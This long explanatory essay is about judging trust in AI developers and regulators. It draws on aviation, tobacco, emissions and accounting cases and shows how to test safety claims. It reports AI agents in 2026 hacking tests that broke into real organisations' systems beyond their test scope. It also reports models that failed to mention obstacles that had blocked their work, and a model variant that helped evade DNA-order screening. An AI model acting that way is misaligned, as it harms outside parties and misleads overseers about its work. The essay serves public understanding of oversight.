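# Judging how far to trust AI developers and their regulators

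## What it means to trust an AI company or regulator the right amount

The public trusts AI developers and regulators when it relies on companies to tell the truth about the AI systems they build, and on public bodies to notice and act when something is wrong with those systems. This trust matters because very few people can examine an AI system themselves. A hospital buying software, a reporter or a local official hears that a model is safe or dangerous from someone with a stake in the answer, and has to decide how much to rely on the claim. People can err by believing or doubting such claims too readily, and both mistakes occurred in 2026.

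### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the party being relied on. People confuse the two in everyday speech. A swindler, for example, may be widely trusted without deserving it. People also usually trust someone to do a particular thing, rather than trusting them without qualification.

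In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that trust depends on the task. She would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, and she thinks the sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?" is "To do what?" Opinion polls miss this distinction because they ask about whole professions at once. O'Neill therefore rejects the idea that society needs more trust. The clients of Bernie Madoff, the financier who cheated hundreds of people out of billions of dollars, trusted him a great deal. She wants people to trust only the trustworthy, which means they have to judge trustworthiness first.

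Developers and governments have a motive to want trust whether or not they deserve it. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the trustworthiness of AI systems fundamental to their development and deployment and to democratic governance. A company in a hurry may find it easier to raise confidence in its systems than to make them more trustworthy. Trust in one party also does not carry over to another. *Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on public attitudes to AI, distinguishes trust in a system's competence from trust in technology companies and in government regulators. It also cites work by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans could, under some conditions, increase trust in AI, even though distrust of officials is no evidence that a chatbot is reliable.

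Researchers who study how people use machines call the right amount of trust "calibrated trust." *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits the term to Lee and See, who used it to mean confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), people misuse a system when they trust it too much and leave a useful one unused when they trust it too little.

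Because outsiders cannot observe a company's trustworthiness directly, calibrated trust in an institution has to be defined by the evidence available. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches the evidence that the institution is trustworthy in the matter at hand, and distrust is warranted when the evidence supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can have good justification for trusting a party who is not trustworthy, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a bad judgment. Having no evidence either way is a reason to withhold reliance, but not to conclude that the institution is lying.

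### Competence, honesty and reliability

*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing by O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), divides trustworthiness into honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability, which means staying honest and competent over time. The division is useful because someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. O'Neill has honest, capable friends whom she would not ask to post a letter, because they forget. AI companies and regulators can also be trustworthy in some of these ways and not in others.

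The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had a failure of competence but apparently not of honesty. In July 2026 it ran a hacking test in which AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had open access to the internet. In a small share of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* partly blames the institute's own judgment, because staff had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. Staff also caught the activity themselves, contained it within about an hour of finding it, and published an account. The incident gives some reason to trust the institute to tell the truth about a mishap, but less reason to trust it to contain a dangerous model.

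Meta's Llama 4, a model released in April 2025, raises a question about honesty. Yann LeCun, then on his way out as the company's chief AI scientist, said that the published results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their products. One can object to that without doubting the team's skill. LeCun had an interest of his own, since he was leaving to found an AI company, but he was also admitting a fault at the company where he had spent more than a decade.

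The reliability case is more contentious. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that a rewritten policy replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the change openly and presented it as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve what had not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely see a broken commitment, and that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. That last conclusion seems too strong, since one company's revision is only weak evidence about the others. But anyone who planned around the 2023 commitment can no longer rely on it, even if Anthropic had good reasons for dropping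 it and was candid about doing so.

### What the two errors cost

Unearned trust means accepting something dangerous as safe. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills in environments built by an outside partner, and had told the models that these had no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models then broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. Each company had in effect trusted that the environments were sealed off. The three organisations harmed had no part in that arrangement, and the two that Anthropic first managed to reach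 had not noticed the intrusion. The breaches count against Anthropic's competence, but it found and disclosed them itself, which counts in favour of its honesty about them.

Undeserved distrust means ignoring a true warning or a safeguard that works. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that only selected partners would receive it at first because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes the argument that followed over whether AI-aided hacking had entered a new era or the company was hyping a fairly normal improvement. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* counted seven pages on security among the nearly 250 that accompanied the model and concluded that the security story was "ALL marketing". Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* was also sceptical.

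It was reasonable to start out suspicious. Anthropic stood to gain from looking formidable, and a reader who found only seven relevant pages in 250 could fairly ask for more. But evidence from outside the company made it unreasonable to dismiss its claims outright. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, though models were already improving quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to the model, said the model had helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Mozilla seems unlikely to have publicized flaws in its own product just to flatter a supplier. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* adds that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly regarded AI-written bug reports as unwanted slop.

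In October 2026 a surge of hacking followed the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, attributes the surge to the abilities of current AI models and finds the world "utterly unprepared" after a year of warnings. Häggström does not show that doubt about the April warning caused the lack of preparation, and there may be more ordinary explanations. The harm from undeserved distrust is often this hard to establish, because it consists of people not using the time they had to prepare.

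A person can believe a warning and a reassurance equally and still act differently on them. Calibration is about how strongly to believe a claim, but how much belief a decision needs depends on the stakes. Someone who gives even odds to a warning about software flaws should probably install the updates, because updating is easy. Even odds on a safety claim would be a terrible basis for giving a model control of patient records.

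### Who makes the claims and who checks them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. These companies know the most about their models and have the most to gain from what people believe about them.

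Outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, examine a developer's models or practices and are separate from both the developer and the government. After the break-ins described above (four, by a later count), Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation. Such access usually depends on a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An audit, the most systematic form of outside assessment, therefore deserves less confidence the more the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

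Government testing institutes do similar work with public money. Besides AISI there is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. These institutes measure and report, but only a regulator or another arm of government with legal powers can compel a company to act. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. According to Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt, the government acted on a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, about a jailbreak, which is a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Governments can use such powers badly, and a regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees.

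Developers make most of their safety claims in documents they write themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the document that once contained the pause, is one example, and the company calls it voluntary. Such frameworks have nonetheless served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI points out.

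A system card comes out with a particular model and reports its test results and known risks, often with some findings from outsiders. The 250 pages on Mythos Preview were a system card. A risk report appears periodically, and in it the developer argues how large the danger from its models is. Anthropic's policy sets rules for what its risk reports must contain, what the company may redact and when outsiders review them. A framework contains promises, so the main question is whether the company has kept them. A system card is mostly results, so the worry is selective reporting, as with Llama 4. The value of a risk report depends on its reasoning.

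### Why people cannot simply look

Much of the relevant information is secret, and some of it ought to be. A developer that published exactly how its safeguards work would help people to break them, and companies already withhold details of how somebody might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders can't learn everything they need by testing the public product, because a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. The information that is available takes expertise to interpret and can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company alters its model or the software around it. They conclude that the public needs professional auditors with access to confidential material. Some caution about this remedy is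 warranted because several of them work for organisations that might do the auditing, but the obstacles they describe are real regardless.

Publishing more information would help less than one might hope. Transparency, as O'Neill and Bardrick describe it, only puts content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, follow or assess it. They can instead judge the source. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, and she can see that without knowing anything about knitting. A developer takes a comparable risk when it lets an outsider read its records and publish what they show, and a citizen with no technical training can find out whether it has done so.

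This kind of judgment works best in a fixed order that starts with the specific claim, because a source with a good reputation in one matter may not deserve much trust in another. The overseer comes late in the order because its power to step in determines how much harm follows if the earlier steps went wrong.

1. Pin down what the company or official has claimed, and what evidence would count against it. If nothing could, there is nothing to judge.
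2. Find out who gains if people believe the claim and who pays if it is false. Interested speakers are sometimes right, as Anthropic largely was about Mythos Preview, but their interests show where to look hard.
3. Check the speaker's record: earlier promises, and how earlier incidents came to light.
4. Read what outside assessors found, with an eye to what the developer let them examine.
5. Ask whether any public body could act on bad news, and whether it would.
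6. Combine the answers into one judgment about that one claim, and reopen it when the model changes, which may be next week.

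## Learning from industries that checked their own safety

AI developers produce most of the evidence about their own safety. Makers of aircraft, cigarettes and cars have been in much the same position, as have large companies reporting their own finances. Their history is a reasonable guide to what goes wrong when a company checks itself. The four failures below are unusually well documented because investigators later obtained the companies' internal papers. Aviation's incident reports and the nuclear industry's inspections of its own plants have a better record, and comparing them with the failures shows which features of self-checking matter.

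### Boeing's employees did the regulator's checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it hands much of the checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, confirmed on the agency's behalf that Boeing's designs met its rules, while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

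Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the plane's larger engines affected its stability. In certain conditions MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. When that sensor gave false readings on the Indonesian flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

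The fullest account of what Boeing withheld is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but they had about 600,000 pages of records, and the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016, hours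 after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Much of this broke no rule. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took that as proof that the regulations were inadequate. A statement that a company followed the rules is reassuring only to the extent that the rules are adequate, and this also applies to a statement that an AI developer followed a safety framework it wrote itself.

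Before the first crash, outsiders could not have known about MCAS, but they could have known that Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, were doing the regulator's work while the company raced to compete with a new Airbus model. The stronger evidence was inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress got the survey from a whistleblower. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". It took him five weeks to get a meeting, and production kept increasing.

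After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did. In 2020 Congress passed a law that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. By then, as Brundage and colleagues note, people had lost trust in both Boeing and the FAA. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49% of the FAA staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

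### The tobacco companies paid for the research on smoking

In late 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met to plan a response to studies linking smoking with cancer. They had hired Hill & Knowlton, already the most influential public relations firm in the country according to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the firm's head, John W. Hill, with persuading the companies to fund science rather than shun it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which promised objective research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute". That year they also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

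The tobacco industry was assessing its own product through scientists it paid. The Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which sets out what the courts later found, describes research programmes that company lawyers directed and designed to give favourable results. The companies then cited the results as disinterested science without mentioning who had paid for them. They already had documents on a large number of carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement, yet for more than forty years they maintained that the link with disease was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

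In this case outsiders had plenty of evidence. Two surgeons had published on smoking and lung cancer in 1939, a study in a leading medical journal had confirmed the link in 1950, and by the end of 1953 there were at least five epidemiological studies. A careful reader of the Frank Statement could also have noticed that the companies promised to investigate whether smoking was harmful while declaring, in the same advertisement, their belief that it was not. Outsiders could not have known that the rival companies had agreed not to compete by suggesting that one brand was safer than another, which removed the ordinary commercial reason for any one company to tell the truth.

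*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major British-based tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. The industry promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and improve its access to governments.

Change came through the courts. A 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and US states dissolved three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, and in 2006 a federal judge forbade the companies to recreate them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. The 2006 ruling followed a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the manufacturers' liability for a 50-year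 conspiracy to deceive the public. The government's brief is partisan, but the defense lawyer told the appeals judges that the companies had not challenged any finding of fact. According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court noted that the companies had begun evading the 1998 settlement almost as soon as they signed it.

### Volkswagen knew what the test looked like

Car makers selling in the United States run their own emissions tests and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of them. The standard test takes place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise this test from measurements such as speed, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software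 ran the emissions controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

Anyone with a car and the right instruments could have found that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more on the road than in the official test. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The results, published in May 2014, showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed around or below it. Regulators already had reason to suspect this kind of cheating, because in 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled US charges that their engines polluted more on the motorway than in the official test.

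Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found they still exceeded the emissions limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were holding back approval of its 2016 models. It had put the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The EPA added tests that manufacturers could not predict, and the European Union began requiring road tests.

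The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars did not need the company's permission, and they could compare their readings with a legal limit. Outsiders can test released AI models in a similar way, though the developers' terms of use may restrict them. Most AI risks, however, have no legal limit to compare the results with.

### Enron's auditor was also its consultant

A listed company must have an outside auditor check its accounts. The energy trading company Enron used Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. They see two separate problems: Andersen's auditors had to judge some things its own consultants had helped design, and the firm rewarded its staff for keeping clients happy.

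Enron used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut the profits it had reported since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. By then, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about their work for the company.

Some of this was public. Enron mentioned the finance chief's partnerships in notes to its accounts that baffled professional readers, and a new rule had made it disclose what it paid Andersen for non-audit work. Early in 2001 a few investors and a reporter at *Fortune* were asking how the company made its money, but most people seem to have trusted Andersen's reputation. The usual argument was that a firm of that size would never risk its reputation for a single client. Enron's fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the argument held for the firm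 as a whole but not for the partners in Houston, whose careers depended on the account.

Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the same year, barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Some people now propose a similar inspector for AI auditors. The law reduced the conflict of interest from consulting, but companies still pay their own auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of careless work and of box-ticking that could miss larger problems. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after another of the big firms had given it clean audits for years.

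Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing. Much of the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and audits have a weak record of catching fraud. The same gap could easily develop with AI, because people who read that outside experts have "audited" a model may never learn how much those experts relied on the company's own claims.

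### Two arrangements with a better record

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such near-misses in 1975, and NASA took it over a year later because pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licences.

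Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can tell NASA about things that went wrong through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove identifying details, add the reports to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who makes a mistake is therefore better off reporting it, and NASA does not sell aircraft or have the power to punish the pilot. Brundage and colleagues also conclude from aviation that safety reporting needs structural independence and protection from retaliation.

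Reporting to the scheme is voluntary, so nobody can use its database to work out how common a problem is. Some critics dislike that it lets rule-breakers off. The scheme also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the reports. Soon after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain used the system to complain that the plane's manual was badly inadequate. The MAX kept flying until the second crash four months later.

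The nuclear industry's arrangement looks much more like self-policing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at a site and grades it. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

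It seems to have worked because every owner feared an accident at someone else's plant. Three Mile Island had set back the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the inspectors had a selfish reason to be strict. They also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been asleep on duty.

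American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Plants that run steadily are generally better managed, but mergers and changes in how plants refuel also raised output, and nobody can say exactly how much the inspections contributed. Critics object most to the secrecy, and a public interest group sued to see the institute's reports but lost in 1992. Peer inspection also didn't prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining.

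### Warning signs

Five features recur in the four failures.

1. The party under assessment chooses, employs or pays the assessor. This was true of Boeing's representatives, the tobacco scientists and Andersen. (Credit rating agencies have a similar problem.)
2. The company knows the test in advance. Volkswagen is the plain case, and the tobacco lawyers went further by picking research that was likely to come out well.
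3. Bad news stays inside. In all four cases somebody in the company knew.
4. One body both promotes and polices. The tobacco committee claimed to investigate a product that its founders were defending, and Andersen advised the company it was checking. In the FAA's staff survey, many thought that senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals.
5. People who raise concerns lose the argument for reasons that have nothing to do with the concern, or are afraid to raise them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, including one about lightning protection on a different aircraft.

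The list's obvious weakness is that it comes from cases picked because they failed. If the same features are just as common in cases where nothing went wrong, finding them proves little.

Some of these arrangements are very common. Nearly every listed company pays its own auditor, and most have not had a fraud like Enron's. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, to certify their goods, and Brundage and colleagues report that its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. The European Union lets makers of many products declare themselves that they meet the safety rules, as long as they test against common standards, keep the documentation and accept legal responsibility. Boeing's case is also hard to draw a lesson from, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became extraordinarily safe.

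The nuclear industry's inspectors would do badly on the list of warning signs. The companies they inspect fund and govern the institute and know when inspectors are coming, and the findings stay private. Removing a warning sign doesn't guarantee safety either. Until 1975, a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress split the agency to separate those roles, but the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

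A warning sign is more useful if sound companies rarely show it. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of self-assessing companies are hiding a serious failure, and that 90% of those show a particular sign. If 80% of sound companies also show it, finding the sign raises the chance of a hidden failure from 5% to just under 6%. If only 20% of sound companies show it, the chance rises to about 19%. We don't know the real figures, because official inquiries are held after disasters and not after ordinary years.

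Some of the apparently sound cases are failures that nobody has discovered yet. In 2013, for example, Volkswagen would have counted as a success for laboratory testing. Comparing known failures with all the other cases therefore understates how much the warning signs mean, most of all where deception is easiest.

I think the list still points to a difference in incentives that its features alone do not capture. Tobacco companies and nuclear operators both depended on their rivals' conduct. The tobacco companies enforced silence because the damaging fact was about the product itself, so any company that told the truth would hurt them all. Nuclear operators were threatened by accidents, which strict inspection made less likely. The third and fifth signs are probably the most telling for a related reason. Sound organisations often pay for their own audits, but there is less reason to expect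 them to punish people who report problems. Those two signs are also the hardest to see from outside, and evidence of them usually comes from a whistleblower or a court.

### How much carries over to AI

Brundage and colleagues reviewed how other industries assess safety to help design audits for AI, and they reached broadly similar conclusions. They argue that assessors should be independent and have incentives, such as liability, to be rigorous. They also want auditors to examine how a company is run as well as what it makes, and to keep checking as products change. They favour several layers of testing over one, as with milk, which farmers, processors and government inspectors each test separately. They also draw on penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their computer systems. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt does not show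 that they are strong. The same is true of attempts to get round an AI model's safeguards.

They don't present these industries as gold standards, and their examples, like the list above, illustrate lessons without testing them. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep technical experts, so private auditors should do most of the work under public oversight. Boeing's influence over the FAA supports this argument, but Andersen's failure counts against it, because Andersen was a private auditor that had plenty of expertise but lacked independence.

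AI is also harder for outsiders to judge than any of these industries. The EPA had a legal limit for nitrogen oxides, accountants have detailed rules, and food safety rests on more than a century of research. Brundage and colleagues found that AI assessors still use different methods and different thresholds for danger, and often don't state what would count as a pass. One assessor may therefore pass a model by a standard that another would reject, without either being dishonest.

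By tracing crashes back to their causes over decades, air crash investigators have gained a good idea of which precautions help. Nobody can yet say which AI safeguards prevent catastrophes, because there have been too few catastrophes to compare. Small incidents could provide some of the missing evidence, as near-misses did in aviation, if developers report them to somebody outside. The containment failures that Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026 are the sort of incident such reports would cover.

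A clean safety record should count for less with an AI developer than with an airline. Airlines have flown an enormous number of flights on technology that changes slowly, while an AI developer has a few years' experience with a series of quite different products, the latest of which may have been out for a month.

Most industries got strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States began to require approval of new medicines before sale after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. American aviation was a partial exception. According to Brundage and colleagues, industry leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed air travel could not reach its commercial potential until the federal government made it safer.

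## Working out what a safety claim says and what would prove it

AI developers have short track records, so trust in them depends more on what they claim about the models they are selling now. They make those claims in long documents that mix very different kinds of statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers topics from how the model answers users under 18 to whether it reasons about how it will be graded. A reader can't judge such a document true or false as a whole, but can sort its statements by the evidence that would settle them. Nearly all are promises about conduct, reports of tests, claims that a safeguard is in place, or conclusions about risk.

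### Four kinds of claim

In a promise about conduct, a company says what it will do, usually on some condition. For example, it may promise to pause development if a model turns out to be too dangerous, or to share test results with the government. Internal records, release dates and employee testimony can show whether it kept the promise, but only after the condition has arisen. Until then, readers can judge the promise by whether an outsider could tell if the company broke it. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause did well on this test, since people noticed when the company replaced it. A promise to "consider" a pause is much harder to check, because a company could do almost anything and still have considered one.

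In a test report, a company states that it ran a particular test and got a particular result. Another team can confirm this by repeating the test and getting a similar result. A different result counts against the claim, as does finding that the company tested something other than the product, which was the complaint about Llama 4. Even an accurate test report supports less than people tend to assume. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent runs, the standard calculation at 95% confidence still allows a true failure rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, a service handling a million such requests a day would fail about 6,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users send.

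A statement that a safeguard is in place usually contains two claims, that the safeguard is running and that it works. An inspector with access to the live system can confirm that it is running. Only people who try to get past it can find out whether it works. If one attempt succeeds, that disproves any claim that the safeguard "prevents" something, but not a claim that it makes it harder.

No single observation can confirm a conclusion about risk, such as that a model is safe enough to release. The conclusion depends on test reports, safeguards, promises and assumptions about the world, such as that criminals can't get the same help elsewhere. A critic can refute it by showing that one of these is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of the models it released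 in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. These ratings are conclusions about how dangerous the models' abilities are. Releasing the models is reasonable only if the safeguards are also strong enough, which a critic could dispute while accepting the ratings. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a much fuller argument of the same kind.

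Readers often go from a test report to a conclusion about risk without noticing the step. OpenAI guarded against this six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, when it expanded the card's account of its limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Developers revise these documents after release, so anyone quoting one should note the version's date.

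### Rewriting a vague claim

OpenAI's release note *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developer and users intend. No result could refute the alignment claim, because no agreed measure ranks all the world's models by alignment, and OpenAI cannot test its rivals' unreleased ones. The note also reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI isn't necessarily being evasive about alignment, since mathematics has good tests and alignment does not, but a reader should give the mathematics score much more weight than the alignment claim.

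A sentence in OpenAI's safety overview is easier to repair: "GPT‑6 Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios." The text around it supplies some of what is missing. The comparison is with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scenarios are difficult requests taken from real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. With invented numbers, a checkable version would be:

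> Under the scoring rules in the appendix, GPT-6 Astra as released on 3 September gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of the 2,000 requests described there, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.1%. Astra refused no more of the harmless requests than Sol did.

Someone could now show that this claim is wrong, because the model version, the comparison, the requests, the scoring rules and the numbers are all fixed. The claim's last sentence matters because a model that refused everything would look extremely safe. OpenAI can't publish its users' private requests, so an outsider would still need access to them or a similar set. The system card spends about three pages on these tests. When a summary is vague, the first step is to look for the numbers it summarises.

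OpenAI's November release note, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This test report is more believable because it goes against the company's interest. The note also makes a claim about a safeguard, that instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. To make that claim checkable, OpenAI would have to publish the instructions and report how often the models failed to mention such obstacles with and without them. The claim also covers only Codex, so people using the models through other software may not have those instructions.

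A safeguard claim can be true of an AI product but false of the underlying model. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests whether AI models will help people evade that screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that OpenAI supplied with its separate biological filters switched off. That variant refused only 2.1% of requests for such help, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company sent an updated variant that refused 100%. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused every request.

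So the product refused all along, but the model itself did not reliably refuse until OpenAI fixed it. This matters because an attacker may get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The word "refuses" also needs a definition, because in some runs the early variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio notes that this help could still transfer to a harmful sequence.

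### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

The idea of asking developers for claims that outsiders can check goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Miles Brundage, who also led the 2026 work on auditing, was then at OpenAI, and several dozen people from universities, companies and think tanks contributed. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles that bound them to very little. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind aircraft safety rather than on manufacturers' publicity.

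Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They did not mean mathematical proof, and they expected the attainable certainty to vary from one claim to another. They sorted the ways of supplying evidence into three families:

- Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their behaviour more visible. Examples are outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
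- Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system. The group proposed logs of how developers built and used it, research into how models work internally, and techniques for learning from data without exposing it.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the computers. They include secure chips, exact measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics who want to check companies' results.

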